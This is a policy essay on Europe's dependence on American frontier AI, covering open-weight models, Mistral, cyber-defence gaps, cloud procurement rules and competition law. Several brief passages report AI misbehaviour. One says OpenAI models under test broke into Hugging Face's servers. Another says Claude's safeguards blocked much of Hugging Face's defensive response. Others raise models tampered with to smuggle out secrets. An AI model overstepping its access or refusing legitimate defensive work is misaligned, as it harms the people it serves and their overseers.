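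The index might score Large 4 slightly too low. The coding category is 60 per cent FrontierCode and 40 per cent Terminal-Bench, so Mistral's published results would give the model 28 points for coding instead of the 18.9 in Raschka's data. That would raise its overall score only to about 28.

Mistral's claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding is correct, but only narrowly. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, also called it the best "on cyber in particular", but two Chinese models score higher on the Cyber Index in Mistral's own chart. In blind comparisons of code, people preferred Large 4 to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 64 per cent of cases, but to Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22 per cent. Europe's open models have thus roughly caught up with China's in coding, but both remain far behind the best American models.

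### When the gap matters

For many jobs, the difference between frontier models and weaker ones hardly matters, although the AI Office's experts call weaker models an imperfect substitute. Suppose the machine-tool maker in Stuttgart has an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails, compares the delivery dates with its own orders and flags delays. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost per task of $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. These averages come from its own tests, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of reading emails.

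Assume Fable 5 handles 97 per cent of the emails correctly and GLM-5.2 handles 90 per cent, and that an employee spends $10 worth of time correcting each mistake. Including corrections, an email costs an average of $3.05 with Fable 5 and $1.32 with GLM-5.2. Fable 5 is cheaper overall only if a mistake costs more than about $35. A missed delay that stops production for a day costs far more than that, so the better choice depends on whether somebody notices mistakes early.

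The success rates in this example are invented, so the company in Stuttgart should measure its own. A few hundred old emails with known answers would be enough for a first test. Artificial Analysis runs a similar test with 657 business workflows in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other office programs, where an agent must finish the task without breaking the company's rules.

Price alone is no reason to leave American suppliers, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per task, less than the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The advantage of GLM-5.2 is that a company using it can keep a copy.

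In cyber defence, the gap matters much more because an attacker may have the better model. Suppose a bank's software has 100 undiscovered flaws. The best closed model can find 60 of them, and the best open model can find 40 of those 60. If the bank has the closed model and criminals have the open one, the bank can repair everything the criminals could find, plus 20 flaws that the next open model might reveal. If the bank loses the closed model, it can still find the same 40 flaws as the criminals, but it has to repair them before the criminals exploit them. If the bank has only the open model and the attacker has the closed one, perhaps because the attacker is an intelligence service or has found a way around the safeguards, the attacker can find 20 flaws that the bank cannot, and one may be enough for an attack.

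A defender with frontier access therefore has a head start until an equally capable open model comes out. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put that head start at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model four months older. On the network attacks, which require dozens of steps in the right order, it matched one almost seven months older.

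The networks had no human defenders, so the results are a better measure of the gap between the models than of the danger to a well-run bank. AISI also warned that the open models may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, considered GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model in cyber when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

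Some attacks need no frontier model. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The bank's best protection against such attacks is to install updates quickly, which it can do without Claude.

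Closed models can also fail people who are defending against an attack. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, Nolan reports, so they switched to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that open models can help stop millions of further attacks. Another expert, Papadatos, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can. Both points can be true, but Europe cannot take open models away from the gangs, so a hospital gains nothing by refusing to use them.

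### A European developer at the frontier

Mistral is the only European company with a realistic chance of competing at the frontier soon. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). That was the largest sale of shares to investors by any European technology company. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mistral's yearly revenue had reached $400 million in February, 20 times the level a year earlier, and that the company was aiming for $1 billion by the end of 2026.

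Mistral has raised little money by American standards. In the spring, OpenAI had raised $180 billion, Anthropic $59 billion and Mistral $2.9 billion, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. The September round roughly doubled Mistral's total, but Anthropic's spring figure is still about nine times as large.

Mistral has used its money efficiently. It trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, those nearly 6 million chip-hours would have cost about $23 million, not counting failed experiments, later training or the salaries of a science team of roughly 300.

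In the weeks after the preview on 6 October, Mistral gave the model more reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour what works. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, from 28 to 41 per cent. Such a fast gain is encouraging, but Mistral was training the model for coding, and the improvement may not carry over to science or law. Franzen also cautions that results on another coding test, DeepSWE, depend on the software around the model. The public leaderboard, which uses each model's best published configuration, shows different results from Mistral's chart.

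Computing power is the harder limit. The cluster that trained Mistral's Large 4 draws 10 megawatts, while Meta is planning one of 5 gigawatts, 500 times as much. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *French start-up Mistral raises $830m for data centre in Paris* (2026). It is also planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX.

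The EU's own programme, the European Frontier AI Initiative, has the official aims of competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI. The expert advice on the initiative that the European Commission published in July gives no budget, so the individual programmes are the best guide to the initiative's size. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to develop an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. The model must have the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Mistral's previous large model already had 675 billion, and its Large 4 has a trillion.

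In a separate research call, described in CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, the EU asks for a model that has state-of-the-art performance, handles images as well as text, works as an agent and uses little energy. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million, about 4 per cent of what Mistral raised in September, to find and build three European frontier developers. It is beginning with ten teams, which get computing power and support for 24 months.

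Ward-Jackson and McBride argue against racing for the frontier in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Lawfare. They consider the capital, energy and research out of reach and cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and ten years. That estimate covers much more than an AI model, and Mistral has since shown that a good model costs a tiny fraction of it. Tarkowski and Sieker give more relevant figures for private AI investment in 2024, which was $109 billion in the United States and $19 billion in the whole EU. They want publicly controlled open models instead, and consider the Frontier AI Initiative the most important part of EU policy for this, provided it insists on open source.

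Europe has reason to try to build frontier models even if it does not overtake the Americans. Lennart Kuhn of the German research centre DFKI told DW that whether Mistral can do so soon is not the key question, because customers also care about control over their data, legal compliance and infrastructure. The AI Office's experts think private investors must carry most of the effort. They recommend first removing obstacles, above all the shortage of computing power and energy, and then having governments back a few risky projects, including approaches unlike today's models. An alternative approach is probably Europe's best chance of reaching the frontier, since with the current one it would have to outspend the Americans.

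Mistral is already useful as insurance, because an American order to Anthropic does not bind it and no American company decides which Europeans may use its models first. But it still needs Nvidia chips to grow, and its ownership is only partly European, since the South Korean company Samsung led its September funding round. If the US government cut off all American models, much of Europe would turn to Mistral on the same day and send it far more work than its machines could handle. Other companies could help by running Mistral's Large 4 on their own hardware, since its weights are public.

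### Open-weight models run in Europe

Once downloaded, an open-weight model runs without any connection to its developer, so the developer cannot recall it. AISI points out that this also makes open models dangerous, because the developer cannot monitor how people use them or block criminals, and users can train away most of the safeguards.

The law can still restrict the use of a downloaded model. Mistral publishes Large 4 under its own licence, which users have to follow. Stock suggests that Chinese models may face export controls in future. A bank would probably stop using a model that became illegal for it or its American subsidiary to use, even though nobody could delete the bank's copy.

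The largest models need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about a terabyte of memory, so it needs a server with several of the biggest AI chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Only 49 billion of its trillion parameters are active at any one time, which lowers the cost of running it. A smaller company can rent the machines from a European cloud provider or choose a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

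Open-weight models can be cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 was wider, at $0.28 against $12.50. These were advertised prices, but a hospital with its own server pays for it even when it is idle. A technical team can try an open model within days. Adapting it to the hospital's work and approving it for use with patients would take months, so the hospital has to do both before a cut-off.

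China leads in open models partly because others have pulled back. Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, said in June 2026 that the Americans had moved to closed models and that European open ones were "not impressive". Large 4 has since weakened his criticism of European models. American companies still publish some open models, but Beam, a new one from Reflection AI, scored 3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, against 40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Experience matters too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considers skill the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success and traces the company's family of models to research at Tsinghua University in 2021. Publishing the weights also suits a company with few chips, because users run the models on their own hardware.

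Europeans worry about Chinese models for two reasons. The first is that if a company sends its questions to a server in China, the Chinese authorities may be able to read them. Running the model in Europe solves this problem. The second is that a developer could alter a model so that it smuggles secrets out of a company's systems. Stock, who raises this risk, sells a competing product, but such tampering is technically possible, and nobody can reliably detect it by inspecting the model's weights. The risk is small if the model only summarises documents on a machine without an internet connection. It is much larger for an agent that writes software and sends emails, so a company should limit which systems the agent can reach and check the code it writes.

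The supply of new versions is less secure than the copies users already have. Chinese developers also hold back models they consider risky. Axios reported in August that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The American chip rule of November 2026 may slow Chinese developers further by making it harder to rent Nvidia chips abroad. If a model is six months behind the frontier at release, its users are a year behind by the time a successor arrives six months later, or 18 months behind if the successor takes a year. They can switch to another developer's model in the meantime, unless the chip rule has slowed all the developers.

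A downloaded model keeps working if an American developer is ordered to cut off access, if American data centres run short of computing capacity, or even if relations with China break down.

### Keeping the skills to build a model

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose "AI latency" as a way to prepare for a time when no new open models become available. The name is an analogy to countries that have no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly. Their main example is Japan, which has a large nuclear industry and a stock of plutonium. Europe would use American AI in normal times but keep the people, data and machines needed to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis.

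The plan has five parts:

1. A permanent laboratory would practise adapting the leading open models, both by training them further and by distilling them into smaller ones. Singapore does this in its SEA-LION programme, which builds on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
2. Governments would pay for good specialised data and shared computers on their own soil, powerful enough to train a model from the beginning.
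3. Europe would keep experts for every stage of the work, from preparing the data to testing the result.
4. Public authorities would buy some open-source AI and regularly practise switching from one model to another.
5. The participating countries would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export restriction, so that they do not argue about it when it happens.

The proposal would start with a small coalition instead of waiting for the whole EU. Each member would need a strong institution of its own, such as Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain. The proposal doesn't include a cost estimate, but Large 4's training cluster gives some idea. It equals about 0.5 per cent of the AI data-centre capacity Europe is expected to have at the end of 2026, which governments could afford.

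Training a new model in response to a cut-off would be slow. Mistral needed about two months to train Large 4 and several more weeks to improve it, with the chips already installed and an experienced team. A group that started only once a crisis began would take longer. The June 2026 cut-off lasted less than three weeks, so a new model would have arrived long after it ended. The capacity to train a model when needed (latency) therefore protects against long interruptions, but users would still need a downloaded model for the first months.

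The nuclear comparison is also limited because plutonium keeps for decades, while a team that last trained a model two years ago is out of date. The plan's laboratory addresses this because its staff would adapt models continually. I think the laboratory is the best part of the proposal, since it would be useful even if the crisis never came. Agreeing on a trigger could easily turn into another lengthy European negotiation, and it seems unnecessary for getting started, because France does not need anyone's permission to train a model.

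### Several suppliers

Large companies say they already use several suppliers. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2026, executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange told Reuters that their companies mix American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*).

Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen from China, Nvidia's open Nemotron, and other American and European models. Cedrik Neike, who runs its factory automation business, said people often confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency, which he considers "absolutely not the way to do it". Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the software company Dataiku, though it admits it does not yet use DeepSeek meaningfully. Orange says its infrastructure can run every open model. None of the three companies said how much of its work goes to each supplier, which matters because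 a contract that a company hardly uses is a weak backup.

The choice of suppliers matters more than their number. A company with contracts for Claude, GPT and Gemini would have had little disruption from the June 2026 order, which covered only Anthropic's newest models, but an order covering every American developer would cut off all three. One American model and one open-weight model on a European server would protect the company better. The cloud provider matters too, because a Mistral model running on Microsoft's machines still depends on an American company.

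Keeping a second supplier costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Qwen, so a company has to test every important task on both and repeat the tests when either model changes. It also loses some of the discount it would get for buying everything from one supplier. In return, it can save money by sending easy tasks to cheap models. These savings are becoming more important as companies let agents work on their own and pay for every token (a piece of a word) the agents process. Orange mentioned that Uber had spent its 2026 token budget in four months.

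Ballesteros and Lundblad, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, define technological sovereignty as the ability to keep choices open. They point out that writing, printing and email were hard to take away once people had them, whereas a few companies and governments can withdraw frontier AI. They therefore recommend running different models for different tasks and keeping alternatives ready. They do not favour buying products just because they are European, since a less capable or less secure system leaves its owner weaker. By their definition, a Chinese open model on a server in Munich adds more to Europe's sovereignty than a poor European model does.

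The French think tank Digital New Deal was more pessimistic in March 2026. It examined 25 national AI strategies and found most countries "structurally dependent" on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, despite heavy spending, according to Szczepanski's *AI: Europe Doomed to Manage Its Dependence* (2026). It regards AI sovereignty as largely a mirage and recommends that governments manage their dependence instead. This view is hard to dispute for chips but seems too gloomy for models, because a company that can replace Claude with Large 4 in an afternoon is much less dependent than one that cannot, even if both run on Nvidia chips.

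Armed forces have the strongest reasons to keep a model of their own. A unit in the field may have no connection to a data centre, and a defence ministry cannot send secret plans to a commercial service. Armed forces reveal little about the AI they use, but the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. In 2025, NATO bought Maven Smart System, which combines military data for commanders, from the American company Palantir. Some European governments are trying to move away from Palantir. ChapsVision, a French data analysis firm, has won contracts to replace it in France and Germany, Marchandon reports. ChapsVision's software uses models from Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, so a government that switches to it may still be using American models.

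## Whether policy can change how the AI market develops

Hosting, bargaining and buying from several suppliers are all ways of working within the AI market roughly as it is. Frederike Kaltheuner objected in July 2026 that Europe 2031 does the same, treating the market as "a force of nature to which Europe can only submit". She argues that Europe is one of the actors that decide how the market develops, so it should ask which kind of market it wants and choose policies that make that market more likely.

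She wrote in response to the scenario's reception. In closed-door meetings, she noticed that within weeks the question had changed from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get access to frontier models at any cost. She argues that governments can err by dismissing a real danger or by spending heavily to prevent one that never arrives. Europe 2031 dramatises the first mistake and leaves out the second, which could cost Europe billions and tie it more closely to three American cloud companies.

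Her criticism applies only to European policy, which never works in the story. Washington and Beijing shape the market throughout by banning strong open models, and Washington also rations access to frontier AI.

### Five premises

Kaltheuner counts five premises behind the scenario and its recommendations:

1. AI matters as much as the industrial revolution did, and society adopts it within years.
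2. The best models keep a real lead over the rest.
3. That lead makes the companies that own it, and their home country, rich.
4. Countries that use frontier models gain more from them than they pay.
5. Europe can still become strong in robotics and industrial AI.

The first premise applies mainly to the United States, because slow European adoption is one of the causes of decline in the story. Kaltheuner challenges it by citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and unevenly. Cloud computing followed that pattern. The share of EU companies that buy cloud services rose from 18 per cent in 2014 to 53 per cent in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

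Spending on AI has grown much faster. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026), a paper for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), cites estimates from the consultancy SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $44 billion in spring 2026, nearly five times the $9 billion of a few months before. That is strong evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that customers have reorganised their work, since a company can buy a lot of AI before changing how its employees work.

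On the second premise, Kaltheuner points out that rivals used to need one to two years to match the best models and now need a few months. By the time they match a model, though, its developer has released a better one. Barczentewicz argues that the economic gap between the best models and the next tier has widened. Both can be right, because six months of progress may be worth more in 2026 than a year was in 2023. Kaltheuner's stronger point is that the story depends on AI speeding up its own development and so making the lead harder to close, which would break with the trend she describes.

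The third premise looks more plausible than it did a year earlier. Kaltheuner notes that the developers have together lost tens of billions of dollars, although some, including Anthropic, have recently reached profitability milestones. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from below 40 per cent to more than 70 per cent as its revenue grew. If that margin applied to all $44 billion of revenue, about $31 billion a year would be left for training new models, salaries and other expenses. Whether this is enough depends on how much the next models cost. Kaltheuner adds that profits enrich shareholders, and that a country benefits broadly only if it taxes and redistributes those profits.

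SemiAnalysis estimates that users' productivity gains are worth five to ten times what they spend on tokens. If so, the fourth premise holds easily on average. But whether the frontier is worth paying for depends on how much value it leaves the buyer after costs, compared with a cheaper model. Suppose the best model produces €8 of value for each €1 spent, and a cheaper model does the same work slightly worse, producing €7.50 of value for €0.12. The buyer keeps €7 with the best model and €7.38 with the cheaper one. Frontier access matters most where the cheaper model cannot do the work at all.

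European success in robotics is the weakest premise. Amazon has more than a million industrial robots, and its cloud division gives robotics start-ups credits that encourage them to build on Amazon's computers. A European robot maker could therefore end up renting its computers from a competitor. The recommendations depend on European success in robotics, but the story of decline does not, because in it China dominates the field.

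### The chance that all of them hold

A reader might give the five premises probabilities of 60, 60, 70, 70 and 50 per cent. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 9 per cent.

They are not independent, because rapid technical progress would make most of them more likely at once. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the reader's probabilities differ between the two cases:

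| Premise | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Lasting lead | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Profit for owners | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Net gain for users | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| European strength in robotics | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 29% | 1% | 15% |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance of all five has risen from 9 to 15 per cent.

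Securing access can be worthwhile even if not all five premises hold. A hospital in Lyon benefits from a good model even if the developer makes no profit and Europe builds no robots. If only adoption, the lead and the gain for users matter, the chance that all three hold is 65 per cent with fast progress and 5 per cent with slow progress, or 35 per cent on average. With the same beliefs, the estimate can therefore range from 9 to 35 per cent, depending on how the reader combines them and which premises the policy needs.

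Even an unlikely danger can justify insurance. Suppose Europe would lose 100 points from American restrictions if the necessary premises held, and a guarantee of access would prevent half of that loss. The guarantee is then worth 17.5 points if the probability is 35 per cent, and 4.5 points if it is 9 per cent. A plan that costs 10 points is worthwhile in the first case but not the second. Kaltheuner is right that the scenario should include this calculation. But uncertainty about the premises does not settle whether Europe should act, because if it did nothing and they held, it would bear the full loss.

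### A crash, cheap models or captive customers

Kaltheuner describes other directions the market could take, and each changes what a guarantee of access is worth.

The first is a sharp correction. Investors are expected to put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by 2031, partly with short-term loans that come due long before the data centres have earned back their cost. If lenders lose confidence, construction could stop even though the technology works. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank for International Settlements have all warned of a correction.

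Over five years, the investment averages between $800 billion and $1.6 trillion a year. Anthropic's $44 billion is 3 to 6 per cent of that. Other companies have AI revenue too, but sales would have to keep growing very quickly to pay for it all. There was no sign of a glut in early 2026. The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and Barczentewicz reports that providers had sold out of chips to rent on demand. Prices also rise before a crash, so these figures are evidence about demand at the time but only weak evidence about 2029.

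After a crash in the AI market, the owners of idle data centres would compete for European customers. A guarantee of access would then be worth little, and it would be worth nothing if the developer that gave it had gone bankrupt. Max von Thun's critical essay in *What Europe 2031 Gets Wrong* opens with a counter-scenario of this kind, in which Europe has gone into debt to subsidise American data centres that now stand idle. Some people at Kaltheuner's meetings hoped that a crash would make room for European companies. She doubts it, because the largest American companies have the most money to survive one. Mistral, which relies on investors, would probably find it harder to raise its next billion.

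The second path is commoditisation, in which customers treat models as interchangeable and buy the cheapest. This could happen if several closed models become equally good, or if open-weight models become good enough for most work, as the industry analyst Ben Thompson expects. Competition would then push the price of AI towards the cost of the computing power it uses. Profits would go to chipmakers, their suppliers (including ASML) and the cloud companies that run models most cheaply.

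Europe would have little reason to pay for guaranteed access to Claude if four other models did the same work. Anthropic's rising margins are evidence that leading models were not yet interchangeable by spring 2026, since sellers of interchangeable goods cannot normally raise their margins. Models are closer to interchangeable for simple tasks. A company that sorts emails can choose among several capable models that cost less than a tenth as much per task as the best one.

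Developers also expect this, and Kaltheuner reports an argument by Narayanan and Akash Kapur that they are moving into business products to escape it. They sell an AI "digital worker" instead of answers. It draws on the customer's files, has permission to use its systems and does some of the customer's routine work. A customer that switches suppliers has to set all of this up again, so it could remain locked in even if the models become interchangeable.

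Suppose the machine-tool maker in Stuttgart could get the same work from a rival supplier for €100,000 a year, but switching would cost a one-time €500,000. Over five years, the rival would cost it €1 million, including the switch. Its current supplier can therefore charge up to €200,000 a year before the company would save money by switching. If the one-time cost fell to €100,000, that limit would drop to €120,000 a year.

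Lock-in makes losing access more damaging, so a guarantee of access becomes more valuable to the customer. But the guarantee doesn't limit the price, so Europe could secure permanent access to American AI and still pay the providers most of what it gains from using it.

These paths also affect how much leverage Europe gets from its customers. Von Thun considers access to the European market one of Europe's best means of pressure. He cites a calculation that AI companies confined to the United States would need an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers, or about $2 trillion a year. A reader commented on his essay that Anthropic no longer depends mainly on subscriptions, and that selling computing power to American companies may earn more. This objection is convincing as long as chips are scarce, for the same reason that the boycott fails in the scenario. After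 a crash or commoditisation, sellers would compete for customers, and the threat of losing the European market would work much better.

### What public bodies would have to buy

If the AI market's direction is not yet fixed, large buyers can influence it. Kaltheuner describes a chicken-and-egg problem for European cloud companies. They cannot justify buying AI chips until they have customers who want to run large open-weight models, but those customers go to Amazon because the European companies lack the chips. A few ministries could solve this by committing to several years of purchases, because a cloud company can show a bank the signed contract when it seeks a loan for the chips.

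Private companies already use this method. Leevi Saari, whom Kaltheuner cites, says the hyperscalers run something like a private industrial policy, offering subsidised computing power and financial guarantees to the firms that build on them. Even successful European companies find this hard to resist. In the discussion with Jahangir, Kaltheuner gave the example of DeepL, a translation company in Cologne that trained its own models on European machines. It later made an agreement with Amazon's cloud division because Amazon was the best choice for serving customers worldwide.

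The EU's main attempt to use public demand is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), still a proposal. It would sort cloud services into four levels:

| Level | Who can supply it | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers from any country that meet basic safeguards | The provider's own assessment |
| 2 | Also foreign-controlled providers, through a separate EU structure that protects against foreign access and disruption | Independent audit |
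| 3 | Providers under EU control, or from a country the Commission has recognised, with EU citizens as staff | Independent audit |
| 4 | Only providers under EU control, using software that no foreign state can materially influence | Independent audit |

Level 1 would be the minimum for almost all public bodies. Governments would assess which public activities matter for public order, in areas such as defence, justice, energy and health, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. Private companies in critical sectors could make the same assessment voluntarily. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the levels will be one of the main points of dispute between the Parliament and the member states.

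A public body could disregard its required level if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost were disproportionate. These exceptions protect hospitals from bad products, but they also weaken the policy's effect on the market, because a European company cannot borrow against demand that disappears whenever an American product is better.

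The Act would also give European suppliers a small advantage in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. Buyers would have to consider a bidder's contribution to European industry, for which the Commission suggests at most 15 of 120 points. Suppose an American bid earns 90 of the other 105 points and none of the 15. A European bid with all 15 wins if it scores at least 76 on the rest. The preference can therefore decide a close contest but not make up for a much weaker product. Governments would also aim to make a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases from innovative small and medium-sized companies.

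*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), a statement by the technology lobby group CCIA Europe, says that users will have far fewer products to choose from. This is an exaggeration for most public bodies, since American companies can qualify for level 1 and possibly for level 2. According to ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, the Commission estimates that only about 10 per cent of public uses need level 3 or 4.

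ICLE expects that share to grow. The Commission could overrule a government that chose too low a level, and could later make the assessments compulsory for private companies in critical sectors. European cloud companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for higher levels. The Commission expects regulated industries to imitate public buyers. ICLE considers this a danger because a rule for ministries would end up restricting banks, but people who want procurement to change the market want it to have this wider effect.

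Timing may be the bigger problem. The target for adopting the Act is the end of 2027. Governments would then have a year to complete their assessments and up to another year to change providers, so the last ministries might not switch until the end of 2029. In Europe 2031, rationing begins in April 2029.

### How far public money goes

The Commission wants European companies to double their share of the European cloud market to 30 per cent by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The market was worth €61 billion in 2024. If it stayed that size, they would need about €9 billion more in yearly sales to reach the target.

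The amount that levels 3 and 4 could contribute depends on the public sector's share of the market. The table shows the result for three possible shares, assuming that a tenth of public spending is at one of these levels. It compares each result with the €200 billion that the Commission expects new data centres to cost by 2036, or roughly €20 billion a year.

| Public share of the cloud market (assumed) | Public spending per year | Of which levels 3 and 4 | Compared with yearly investment needed |
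|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €6.1 billion | €0.6 billion | 3% |
| 20% | €12.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 6% |
| 30% | €18.3 billion | €1.8 billion | 9% |

In the middle case, reserved demand would provide about an eighth of the extra sales that European companies need, and less if they already serve some of these customers. Only part of that revenue could go into new data centres, because it also has to pay for electricity and staff. The amounts will grow with the market. The broader estimate of all European spending on cloud services and software, €264 billion, gives €5.3 billion for the top two levels on the same assumptions, but much of that spending is on ordinary software.

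So public purchases at the top levels cannot finance Europe's data centres, but they could make a large difference to a model developer. Mistral's yearly revenue was $400 million in February 2026, about a third of the €1.2 billion in the middle row. If governments spent even a quarter of that €1.2 billion on running European or open-weight models, they would be a dependable customer for Kaltheuner's cloud companies and Mistral. The four levels do not ensure this, because their rules apply to the cloud service and mostly do not cover which model runs on it.

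The European Commission lists early government demand among the reasons American cloud companies pulled ahead, and mentions a $600 million contract that the CIA gave to Amazon's cloud division in 2013. This precedent is only partly encouraging for Europe, because Amazon already had a popular product by then, and helping a leading company grow is easier than creating one.

Europe's own attempts are much smaller. In April 2026 the Commission chose four providers for a sovereign cloud contract worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year for all four. Three offer services that no company outside the EU can block. The fourth relies on a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google, which European cloud associations called "sovereignty washing".

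Barczentewicz compares the four winners with SemiAnalysis's ranking of providers that rent out clusters of AI chips. Only one is in the top three tiers, so a provider can meet the legal standard and still be bad at providing AI computing. The EU has just three companies in those tiers: Nebius (formerly part of the Russian company Yandex), Scaleway and Gcore.

SemiAnalysis estimates that training a large model on a third-tier cluster costs about 15 per cent more in total than on a second-tier one at the same hourly price, because of breakdowns and delays. In its example of running a model, the difference is less than 1 per cent. Very large models are more demanding, but the small difference suggests that European governments would lose little by running medium-sized open models on European clouds. Procurement should probably start there.

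### The right to leave a supplier

The Data Act, an EU law that has applied since September 2025, gives customers the right to switch cloud providers. Any company that sells cloud services in the EU, wherever it is based, must help customers transfer their data and applications. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including moving the data out. In the Stuttgart example, this lowers the company's cost of moving, and so lowers the price its current supplier can charge even if the company stays.

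Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in early 2024, before the EU's Data Act required it. European cloud providers' market share has stayed at about 15 per cent since then, so transfer fees were evidently not the main obstacle to switching. A customer leaving Amazon also has to rewrite software that depends on Amazon's own databases and security tools, and needs an alternative worth moving to. The European Commission admits in its proposal that the Data Act allows customers to switch but is not enough to make switching practical.

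When customers switch AI models, moving their data is often easy, and many developers accept requests in much the same format. Digital workers are harder to replace because the new one needs the old one's permissions, connections to other programs and record of past work. An interoperability rule, which would require products from different companies to work together, could make suppliers hand these over in a standard form.

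Kaltheuner would like such rules in place before companies build their routines around one supplier. She is also concerned about orchestration software, which assigns each task to a model. If it comes from Microsoft or OpenAI, it may send most of the work to its owner's models. An independent product could send easy tasks to a cheap open model and difficult ones to Claude, and losing one supplier would then disrupt customers less. Public buyers could ask for this in their contracts without waiting for a new law.

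The EU can also use the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. These duties apply only after the Commission has formally named a company as a gatekeeper. In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations, two into individual cloud providers and one into whether the DMA suits the cloud market, but by June 2026 it had named no gatekeepers for cloud services. Naming one would restrain its conduct towards customers and rivals, but would not give European competitors any chips.

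### Competition cases on bundling

Competition law can also bar a dominant company from making customers take one product to get another. Kaltheuner told Jahangir that the leading closed models come bundled with the three large American clouds, so demand for the models becomes demand for those clouds. She cites investigations by the British, American and European authorities that found the cloud market concentrated, and sees strong evidence that the leading companies abuse their position. She questions whether one company should be allowed to run the cloud, develop the model and sell the finished application.

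Her example is Lovable, a Swedish start-up whose product lets people build software by describing it. The company relies on Anthropic's models and runs mainly on Google's cloud, and both suppliers want to sell similar products. Such a supplier knows roughly how much its rival's product costs to run and can change the price it charges that rival.

A bundling case against Anthropic would be difficult to win. Customers can get Claude from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, so no single cloud company can make using its machines a condition of access. A rule requiring developers to offer their models to qualified European clouds on the same terms as other clouds would address the problem more directly. Developers would object that each additional host makes the model weights more likely to be stolen, and the US government could still forbid their transfer.

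The Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft achieved more by helping competitors than by giving customers another version of Windows. It ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without its media player, but Microsoft sold that version at the same price as the full one, and hardly anybody bought it. The decision also forced Microsoft to disclose how Windows exchanges data with servers. The developers of Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's server software, received the documentation at the end of 2007 and could use it to improve their product.

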